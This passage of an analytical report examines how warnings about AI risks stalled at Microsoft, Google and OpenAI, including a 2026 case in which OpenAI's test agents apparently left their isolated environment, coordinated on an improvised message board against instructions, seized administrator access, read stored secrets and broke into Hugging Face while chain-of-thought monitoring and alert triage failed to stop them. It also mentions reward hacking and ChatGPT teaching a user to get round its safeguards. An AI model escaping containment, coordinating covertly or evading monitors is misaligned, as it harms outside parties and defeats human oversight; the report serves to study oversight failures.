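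Jones wrote to OpenAI through its website on December 9 and says he heard nothing. On December 14 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and told his managers about it. His manager soon relayed a demand from Microsoft's legal department that he delete the post. He deleted it because he expected an explanation. He says the legal department never gave one, though he asked repeatedly over the next month.

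In late January 2024, fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, and 404 Media traced some of them to a group that used Microsoft's tool. Jones then wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress. Microsoft responded that it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels so it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones pointed out that he had used them on December 1. Microsoft also said it had investigated and that his techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. Microsoft later said a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and also found that the technique did not work.

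On March 6 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. His main complaint was now that Copilot Designer produced harmful images even when users had not asked for them. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes returned a sexualized picture of a woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). According to CNN, Jones said he had found more than 200 worrying images. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool or at least market it only to adults. He asked the board to investigate why the company kept selling AI products without disclosing known risks, and how it handled reports about them.

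Microsoft's denial in January does not answer Jones's complaint in March, because a filter may well block one particular trick and still let through disturbing images that nobody tried to get. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that CNBC reproduced some of the images he described. His evidence for the later finding is therefore stronger than his evidence for the original vulnerability, which both companies say they tested and rejected.

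### What changed in the product

Microsoft changed the product twice in those months, each time after publicity. 404 Media's *Microsoft Makes Swift Changes to AI Tool* reported that the company added protections after press coverage of the Swift images. By March 8, two days after Jones's letters, Microsoft had also blocked prompts such as "pro choice," "pro life" and "four twenty," which had produced some of the images he complained about, as well as requests for images of children playing assassins with assault rifles. The tool still produced violent car crash scenes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft told CNBC, in a statement quoted by Neowin, that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

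The timing suggests that publicity led Microsoft to add these filters after the internal report had failed to, though the company may already have been working on some of them. Microsoft never withdrew the tool, and Jones kept his job. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had received his letter but said nothing more, and AIWI found no public sign that the board acted on his requests.

The March changes also cast doubt on the decision to send Jones to OpenAI, which would have made sense if the flaw was in OpenAI's model. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same model without producing the same harmful images, because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If so, Microsoft had to fix its own safeguards, and in March it blocked the prompts itself. Microsoft's incident team had asked whether the report involved an attack on the company's network, but once the answer was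 no, nobody on the team seems to have asked whether a Microsoft product was harming people.

### Who controlled the message

A large company needs someone to summarize warnings for executives. At Google, Gennai had clear authority to do this because she ran the review team, and executives would naturally treat her version as the team's view. The reviewers therefore depended on one person's judgment. At Microsoft, no one was responsible for a report like Jones's. An incident responder could close it in a day, and a product leader could describe it to OpenAI in whatever words they chose.

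Jones knew where his finding had stopped because he received the message closing the case, so he could rebut Microsoft's statement with a date and a quotation. But he had not heard from OpenAI, and he told the board he still did not know whether Microsoft had delivered his open letter to OpenAI's directors, CNN reported. Google's reviewers may have known less about where their findings stopped. Someone close to the process learned about the edits, since the Times found out within weeks, but the reporting does not establish whether the reviewers saw the final version in time to object.

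Neither case offers evidence of a working route from an engineer to the board. Neither newsroom's account of the Bard decision mentions the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jones wrote to Microsoft's directors only after three months of trying other channels, and he made the letter public. According to Microsoft's current *Contact the Board of Directors* page, management processes shareholders' messages before forwarding them. The page lists confidential and anonymous channels for concerns about accounting and auditing, but none for concerns about dangerous products.

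### Changes since 2024

Google broke up Gennai's group in early 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that she left her role and 90% of the team moved to the trust and safety division. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form, according to a Wired article that OODA Loop excerpted.

In 2023, two Google employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Google has since made some reviews more formal. Its *2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release, except for small private trials. If the model reaches one of the framework's danger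 thresholds, the release must wait until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk.

That process is stricter than the one Bard went through, but it covers severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot that gives bad diving advice would probably fall outside it. The framework also does not name the governance function or specify whether that function receives the evaluators' own report or a summary. It promises "escalation procedures" without describing them. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin, which is fair because the section is only one paragraph long.

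Microsoft has done more to change how employees report concerns. In November 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company's internal reporting portal had a new category, Trusted Technology Review, where employees can anonymously report concerns that Microsoft has broken its own policies on developing or deploying technology. In his memo, which GeekWire published in full, Smith links the change to reports that Israel's military had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians, and does not mention Jones. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, a dedicated group runs the channel, follows up on reports and sends them to the appropriate teams.

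Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds that the company has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Microsoft also has a severity scale that covers harmful content as well as security flaws. An engineer with Jones's evidence should now find a category for it, and an incident team would have less excuse to close the case on the grounds that no one had attacked the network.

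Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Because these briefings come from the managers who run the program, an engineer whose report those managers had misunderstood or played down would need another way to reach the committee.

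## OpenAI, 2023–2025: two cases in which leadership knew and outsiders were not told

At Google and Microsoft, warnings changed or stopped before they reached the top. In two cases at OpenAI, leaders knew about the problem, and the company considered telling outsiders but decided not to. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the police. In June 2025 OpenAI staff debated whether to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. The company decided not to, and in February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

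Some findings therefore do reach someone who has to decide whether to tell outsiders. It is harder to say how often this happens. Reporters learned of both decisions from people who knew about them. When a single tester dismisses a worrying result, nobody else knows enough to leak it, so press coverage probably overrepresents findings that reached a decision.

### The messaging intrusion

The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reprints the article, which relies mainly on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told employees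 about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's copy of the article, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), reports that they also told the board.

According to the two sources, executives decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the hack a national security threat because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement. It later told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem.

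The first reason is a fair argument against a public announcement, since customers would not have needed to do anything in response. The second is a weaker argument against telling the FBI, which was better placed than OpenAI to find out who the hacker was and whom they worked for. A confidential report would also have had few of the drawbacks of a public one.

In the executives' defense, stolen AI research looked less dangerous at the time. Even in mid-2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm. Some OpenAI employees were more worried because they thought China might be able to steal technology that would later matter to US security.

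### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or key research secrets. In June 2024 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he had first shown it to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

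The Times took this incident to be the messaging intrusion, but it may have been a different one. Patel said in the interview that the superalignment team had just started when Aschenbrenner joined, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023, three months after the all-hands meeting. According to a note on Patel's transcript, an earlier link was withdrawn because it pointed to the wrong incident.

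Aschenbrenner heard that the memo had led the board to press leadership about security. He says he learned within days that leadership was very unhappy with him. He also says that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with directors, and that the HR representative told him worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He concedes that he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

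OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024 and told employees it was for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for AGI, or human-level AI, by 2027–2028. He thought this timeline was already public, since OpenAI had announced a four-year horizon for the superalignment team's work. He says the company also accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders.

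Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had already received a warning over the memo. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that raising them "did not lead to his separation."

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, and he does not deny sending the document. The two sides disagree about whether he would have kept his job without the memo. The written warning and any notes from the dismissal meeting would be the best evidence, but neither is public. Retaliation is hard to prove when the employer also has a separate complaint against the employee. Aschenbrenner turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign an exit agreement. That makes a financial motive for his story unlikely, but he could still be wrong about why the company fired him.

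If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for writing to directors, the warning was a mistake even if the dismissal was justified. Patel suggested the company's best defense, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but found it odd to treat the board as an adversary. The memo gave directors a view of security from someone other than the executives responsible for it. Other employees who learned of the warning would have had good reason not to send memos to the board.

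### The flagged account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities," the Star Tribune reported. Over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer the case to the police.

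The fullest account of the debate is The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian law enforcement. Leaders decided not to, though OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later said the user's activity had not met the company's standard for a referral, which requires a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

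The user opened a second account. OpenAI says it discovered this only after the shooting, when the attacker's name became public, and then passed the account to the police.

### Who made the decision

OpenAI has not publicly named the person who made the final decision not to make a report. The Journal attributed the decision to "leaders," which could mean the chief executive or the head of a review team. Fortune (2026), summarizing the Journal's reporting, instead wrote that the dozen employees made the decision themselves.

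Victims and their families have sued the company, and their allegations are more specific. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Thirty complaints filed on September 2, 2026 also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the global affairs head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief," meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it firsthand.

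Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the decision and that political and public relations considerations did not influence it. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. He did not say whether he had seen the case himself or who made the final decision.

The lawsuits allege that the finding reached the chief executive, but by Kwon's account it may have gone no higher than the investigators and lawyers in his own department. Neither the Journal's report nor OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government about the case mentions the board. The lawsuits may bring out internal messages that could settle the matter. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, citing the Journal and whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

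### The threshold and the changes to it

OpenAI described its standard in two slightly different ways. The spokeswoman referred to credible and imminent risk. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026 that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning." The difference matters because a person can be dangerous without describing a plan to a chatbot.

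O'Leary (2026) wrote that under OpenAI's newer criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. Reviewers now recognize that a user may pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for automated monitoring.

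O'Leary said the work with experts on the criteria took place "several months ago," which would put it before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If reviewers had the looser criteria by late 2025, they could have gone back over accounts they had recently decided not to report, which would have given them a second chance to make the referral before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

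Altman apologized to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has since said that OpenAI has not taken meaningful steps to address the community's concerns.

### Privacy and false alarms

The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 had a good case. They had read the messages and thought the danger might be real. Police can combine a tip with information a company does not have. A ban keeps someone off ChatGPT, at least until they open another account, but it does nothing about what they may be planning.

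OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. People write about violence in fiction, in anger and when they are ill, and most of them never hurt anyone. The company usually made only 15 to 30 referrals a year in total, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes another Journal report. In a meeting, employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

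A hypothetical example shows why false alarms are such a problem. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 alarming accounts in a year, and 10 of the users are planning an attack. The reviewers identify 9 of those 10, but also wrongly suspect 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 people. If OpenAI reported everyone they suspected, the police would receive about 509 names, and fewer than 2% of those people would be planning an attack.

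Finding nine attackers would still be worth 500 wasted checks if each check took an officer an hour and upset nobody. But if armed officers arrive at the homes of people in a mental health crisis, some of the 500 could be seriously harmed. OpenAI cannot control how the police respond, and a reviewer in San Francisco may have little idea what a police force in rural Canada would do.

The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the threshold for reporting to police. He worries that the same duty would spread to email, text messages and stored documents, and that companies would end up monitoring almost everything people write. His argument is strong against a broad legal duty to report but less persuasive about this account, because OpenAI had already read the messages and only had to decide whether to pass them on.

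### Judging the decisions without hindsight

The shooting makes the June 2025 decision look much easier than it was. The public knows about this account because of what its owner later did. Employees may also have wanted to report other users who then harmed nobody, and the public does not know how many. If there were hundreds, the employees' alarm was weaker evidence than it now seems.

In September 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist had revealed more of the conversations and had learned that ChatGPT taught the user how to get around its safeguards. The reviewers can fairly be judged only on the messages they had in June 2025. Local police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, but nothing suggests that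 OpenAI knew this. A tip might have given officers who were already worried the information they needed, or it might have added little to what they had.

Some employees argued for a referral at the time, and OpenAI apparently concluded before the shooting that its criteria were too rigid. This evidence does not depend on hindsight, and it suggests that the threshold was poor, even if the leaders applied it honestly.

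Hindsight, by contrast, makes the executives' silence about the messaging intrusion easy to excuse, because nobody has publicly traced any harm to the theft. But they could not have been sure in April 2023 that the hacker was working alone, and if the hacker had been working with others, the FBI would have lost months.

Geist thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Outsiders cannot do that yet, because the company has not published the reviewers' reasoning or named who approved the decision. He proposes that AI companies disclose their standards for escalating cases and report each year how many users they refer to the police. A commentator in The Tyee (2026) objects that OpenAI still makes the decision alone, though more aggressively than before. Annual totals would not fix that, since they would leave out cases where employees asked for a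 referral and leaders refused. An outside reviewer who could read a sample of those refusals would be more likely to catch a bad threshold before someone got hurt.

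## OpenAI, May–July 2026: warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Those early warnings seem to have stalled long before anyone considered whether to tell anyone outside the company, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case employees got as far as arguing about whether to call the police.

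Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a long technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. A company's account of its own mistakes calls for some caution, but both documents contain facts that embarrass OpenAI. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

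### The sequence of warnings

The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report. The last column gives the stage that each warning reached.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI does not say | Noticed; no sign that it reached triage |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Stopped at triage |
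| July 5 | An outage, and evidence that someone had taken over an internal service | Repaired the service and told its developer about a flaw | Reached the leaders of incident response, without the message board |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected | Nobody had connected it with OpenAI's models |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Reached leadership; OpenAI told the public on July 21 |

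### The team that noticed in late May

The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with software tools. OpenAI meant most of them to work separately, and many to work without internet access. Around May 26, what the company calls an internal team saw an agent taking part in an improvised message board, which agents had set up on an internal service that supplied them with software. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

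OpenAI discloses almost nothing else about this observation. It does not identify the team or say whether anyone wrote the problem down or told a manager. The finding may have gone no further because the team thought it unimportant, because nobody reported it, or because the person who received the report did nothing. OpenAI used the word "disallowed" in August, and the team may not have used such a strong word in May.

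Models often cheat on tests by finding an unintended way to get a good score, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. A researcher who deals with cheating every week could easily, and fairly innocently, have dismissed the message board as one more example. That would be a case of Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance, though OpenAI does not offer this explanation.

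Late May was probably the best time to act. The model that later did most of the damage was trained while agents had the message board and the unintended internet access. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some models for improvised communication, and thinks this probably made them more likely to think of using a message board during the later tests. Someone who understood the finding in May could have corrected the training as well as the test environment, whereas by June 27, stopping one test would have fixed less.

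### The on-call decision of June 27

On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to something scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

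This is the clearest point in the sequence where a warning stopped. The alarm worked, and staff investigated it and learned a good deal about what was happening, but the matter ended at triage. The word "advised" suggests that someone else received the advice and perhaps made the decision, but OpenAI does not say who, or why the staff thought the test could continue.

One likely reason is that a hacking test produces alerts that look like hacking. Once responders had linked the alert to ExploitGym, they may have thought that explained it, although the link showed only where the activity came from. The agents' task was to attack a practice target, but they were using the company's own infrastructure for something else.

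The investigation also missed that agents had gained administrator access to the internal service the day before. The agents kept using that access until July 4, and responders found evidence of it only after the outage. If the on-call staff had paused the test while they looked further, they might have found the evidence in June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

The on-call staff deserve some of the same leniency as the reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI has not published how many alerts they handled that month or how many were harmless. But in the June 27 case, the responders had already identified the behavior that the company later put at the center of its explanation.

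### An outage and its repair

The agents overloaded the internal service, which failed late on July 4. The next day responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On July 6 OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again on July 8.

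OpenAI says the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that point. Yet its responders had identified the message board on June 27, and another team had seen it in late May. OpenAI does not give these leaders' titles, so they could be security managers rather than senior leaders, perhaps only one level above the responders.

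Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect. The responders were fixing a break-in. Agents set up another board within about a day of the restart. Had the responders known that hundreds of agents might try to find each other again, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off for longer, or at least to watch for new messages.

News of the flaw in JFrog's software, by contrast, reached an outside company about a day after the flaw was discovered. Security teams have an established practice that whoever finds a flaw tells the developer. OpenAI's staff had no comparable practice for agents that coordinate with each other against instructions. According to the technical report, such behavior may not "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories." Shane Jones's report met a similar obstacle at Microsoft.

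Findings don't always stall inside companies. Half of what OpenAI learned on July 5 reached an outsider almost immediately, apparently without anyone needing to consult the board. Staff did not pass on the other half, seemingly because they had no category for it.

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

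The alert that led OpenAI to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned a different set of actions, against OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

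Even then, OpenAI had no indication that this activity was related to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account in its evidence. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

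OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened, taking about a day to get from a suspicious alert to the victim and another to go public. That was a large improvement on its handling of the 2023 messaging intrusion, which it never reported to the police. But OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until seven days after it ended, and Hugging Face's records helped it do so. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the credentials would probably still have led OpenAI to call, but later confirmation would have been harder. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI first, from the server name, if OpenAI had not investigated its alert.

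### What OpenAI says about leadership and the board

OpenAI does not say in its technical report that anyone told leadership about the warnings of May and June, or about the takeover that responders found on July 5. It first mentions executives when describing the July response, during which teams across the company reported to them regularly. It mentions the board only in a paragraph on governance at the end of the action plan, where it says that the Safety and Security Committee provides independent oversight and that the investigation and repairs have gone through its established review processes. OpenAI gives no date on which the committee or the full board learned of any warning.

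This is weak evidence that leadership and the board did not know. The report concentrates on technical lessons, and somebody may have briefed an executive in June without the investigators mentioning it. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how staff respond to this kind of incident. The best evidence would be the late-May team's messages, any written record of the June 27 decision and the committee's briefing papers. Some of these may become public, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, Sabin reported.

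### Emails to executives

Leadership did hear one related warning. The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard reprinted the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

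The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that nothing changed afterward depends on the employees' accounts. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives read the warning, replied, and overruled it.

Unlike the warnings of May and June, the emails were about weak monitoring in general, and nothing in the published article suggests that they mentioned a message board or agents on the internet. There is also no public evidence that an executive knew about either before July. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that OpenAI's leaders knew its agents were escaping and let the tests continue. Better triage might have kept the June finding from being lost, but it would not have helped the two people whose emails had already reached the company's leaders.

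The executives' reported answer was about the release date, which has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough. They could have argued instead that monitoring was less urgent because the test environment was isolated. Google's reviewers faced similar pressure before Bard's launch, though the OpenAI employees at least received the reason in writing.

Later events partly support the employees. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and flags signs of misbehavior. The company used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI now says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

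That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the software. More monitoring would also have sent more alerts to the same on-call staff, who had already let one test continue. The employees may also have had other models in mind. The executives' answer was about models due for release, whereas the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

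The Times also spoke to independent security researchers who had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. The Straits Times (2026) ran the same article with an AI-generated summary, according to which OpenAI said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

### The argument from hindsight

OpenAI worded its main concession differently in two documents published the same day. According to the technical report, "with the benefit of hindsight," some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the post, OpenAI went further and wrote that they should have, which admits a mistake. It also wrote that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings were one of the causes of the incident.

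Some of the criticism relies on hindsight, since nobody in late May could have been expected to predict an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the July events the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization, so staff had no earlier example to compare them with. In September Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed inadequate controls combined with models that had improved faster than the company expected.

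But the late-May team and the June 27 responders could see at the time that agents were breaking the test's rules, even if they could not have predicted the attack. Passing a finding up requires only the belief that someone else might need to know about it. The defense is therefore a better justification for continuing the test than for failing to tell the people in charge of incident response.

### What the outside inquiry covered

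OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI, to examine the incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days, but asked them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

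They had unusually good access to the agents' records, working from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An outsider can now learn in some detail why an agent decided to take part.

There is no comparable account of why people let the test continue. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the team that noticed the message board in late May. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week of that period. The June 27 decision and the July 5 outage fell within the dates, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the inquiry's scope. The researchers did not see the company's technical report before publication,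 and checking its claims was not part of their job.

OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

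The inquiry answered the questions OpenAI had agreed to, which were about the agents. It did not independently confirm OpenAI's account of its employees' decisions, and no outsider has checked that account against interviews or internal messages.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta both announced in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests. These announcements make it less likely that OpenAI's difficulty was unique to its staff.

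The timing also suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other two companies to look back through their records, or to publish what they already had. If staff found the incidents only when they searched old records, the companies had failed to notice them at the time. If staff had known for months, either the findings had stalled somewhere above them or leadership had decided not to publish. Comparing when each incident happened, when someone first noticed it and when leadership heard would help show which explanation is right. OpenAI has published at least the first two of these dates for its own incident.

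### New rules for responders

OpenAI's plan for incident response has four main parts. The company will list the kinds of model behavior that staff must escalate, graded by severity. It will set out how reports from employees and automated monitors move through triage. It will specify which teams must join a response. It will also decide in advance who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart.

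The list of behaviors closely matches the late-May finding. It includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, so a team that saw either would no longer have to judge whether it mattered. Including alignment researchers in the response might have helped on July 5, because they would have been more likely than security staff to ask what the agents had been saying to each other.

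OpenAI now also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have applied on June 27, when the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. It would have required them to pause the test even though it was a hacking test, because the alert was accurate.

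The rule will sometimes pause tests needlessly. If a monitor issues 20 severe alerts a month and responders can dismiss only 12 of them within half an hour, they would have to pause eight tests, perhaps seven of them over false alarms. Researchers who lose a day's work each time will want OpenAI to raise the threshold for a severe alert, and a company in a hurry may agree. The rule will protect against a repeat of June 27 only as long as an alert like that day's still counts as severe.

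OpenAI is also building tools that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was the less active of the two models in the intrusion. These steps cover much of what the two employees had asked for.

OpenAI's plan to settle who can pause a test is useful, but the company has not said what happens if that person wants to pause and an executive wants to keep to the schedule. The published changes also do not include a point at which staff must inform the Safety and Security Committee.

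### The September disclosure process

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a process for deciding which cases of misbehavior to make public. It had promised one after confirming that its agents had filled a dormant wiki with posts. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, in The Next Web, points out that OpenAI had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach to regulators within five days, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. Neither a wiki full of agents' messages nor the message board that the team saw in late May clearly belongs in any of these categories.

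Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how the new process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. They put it on one of three tracks:

- "Ready for disclosure": OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- "Minor investigation": it publishes within 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation": it takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves other organizations.

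OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company says it leans toward publishing even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

The late-May finding roughly shows what the process could change. If the team had flagged the message board on May 26 and reviewers had put it on the 12-day track that day, OpenAI would have published a report by June 11, more than two weeks before the on-call decision and a month before the intrusion. The leaders who handled the July outage could then have read about the message board on OpenAI's website. A publication deadline can also help inside a company, because someone has to understand a problem well enough to describe it.

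But the example assumes that the team would have flagged the case. The process allows employees to do so, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had forbidden the team to speak up in May. People who think they have seen routine cheating will not report it. The list of behaviors that staff must escalate addresses that problem better than permission to flag them.

OpenAI published six cases with the new process. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behavior OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest case to October. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice it, and a deadline for publishing what staff have already flagged would not have shortened that delay.

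The third track is the most open to criticism because it generally handles cases that involve other organizations, where outsiders have the most at stake. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing details of a flaw before the victim has fixed it can invite more attacks. A deadline for telling the victim privately would solve most of the problem, but Fried and Sabin do not report one.

The appeal also stops at senior leadership, and in Fried and Sabin's account the process has no route to the board. An appeal to senior leadership is enough when a reviewer has misjudged a case and an executive is willing to look again. But the two employees who warned about monitoring had already written to top executives, so an appeal would have taken them back to the people who had turned them down.

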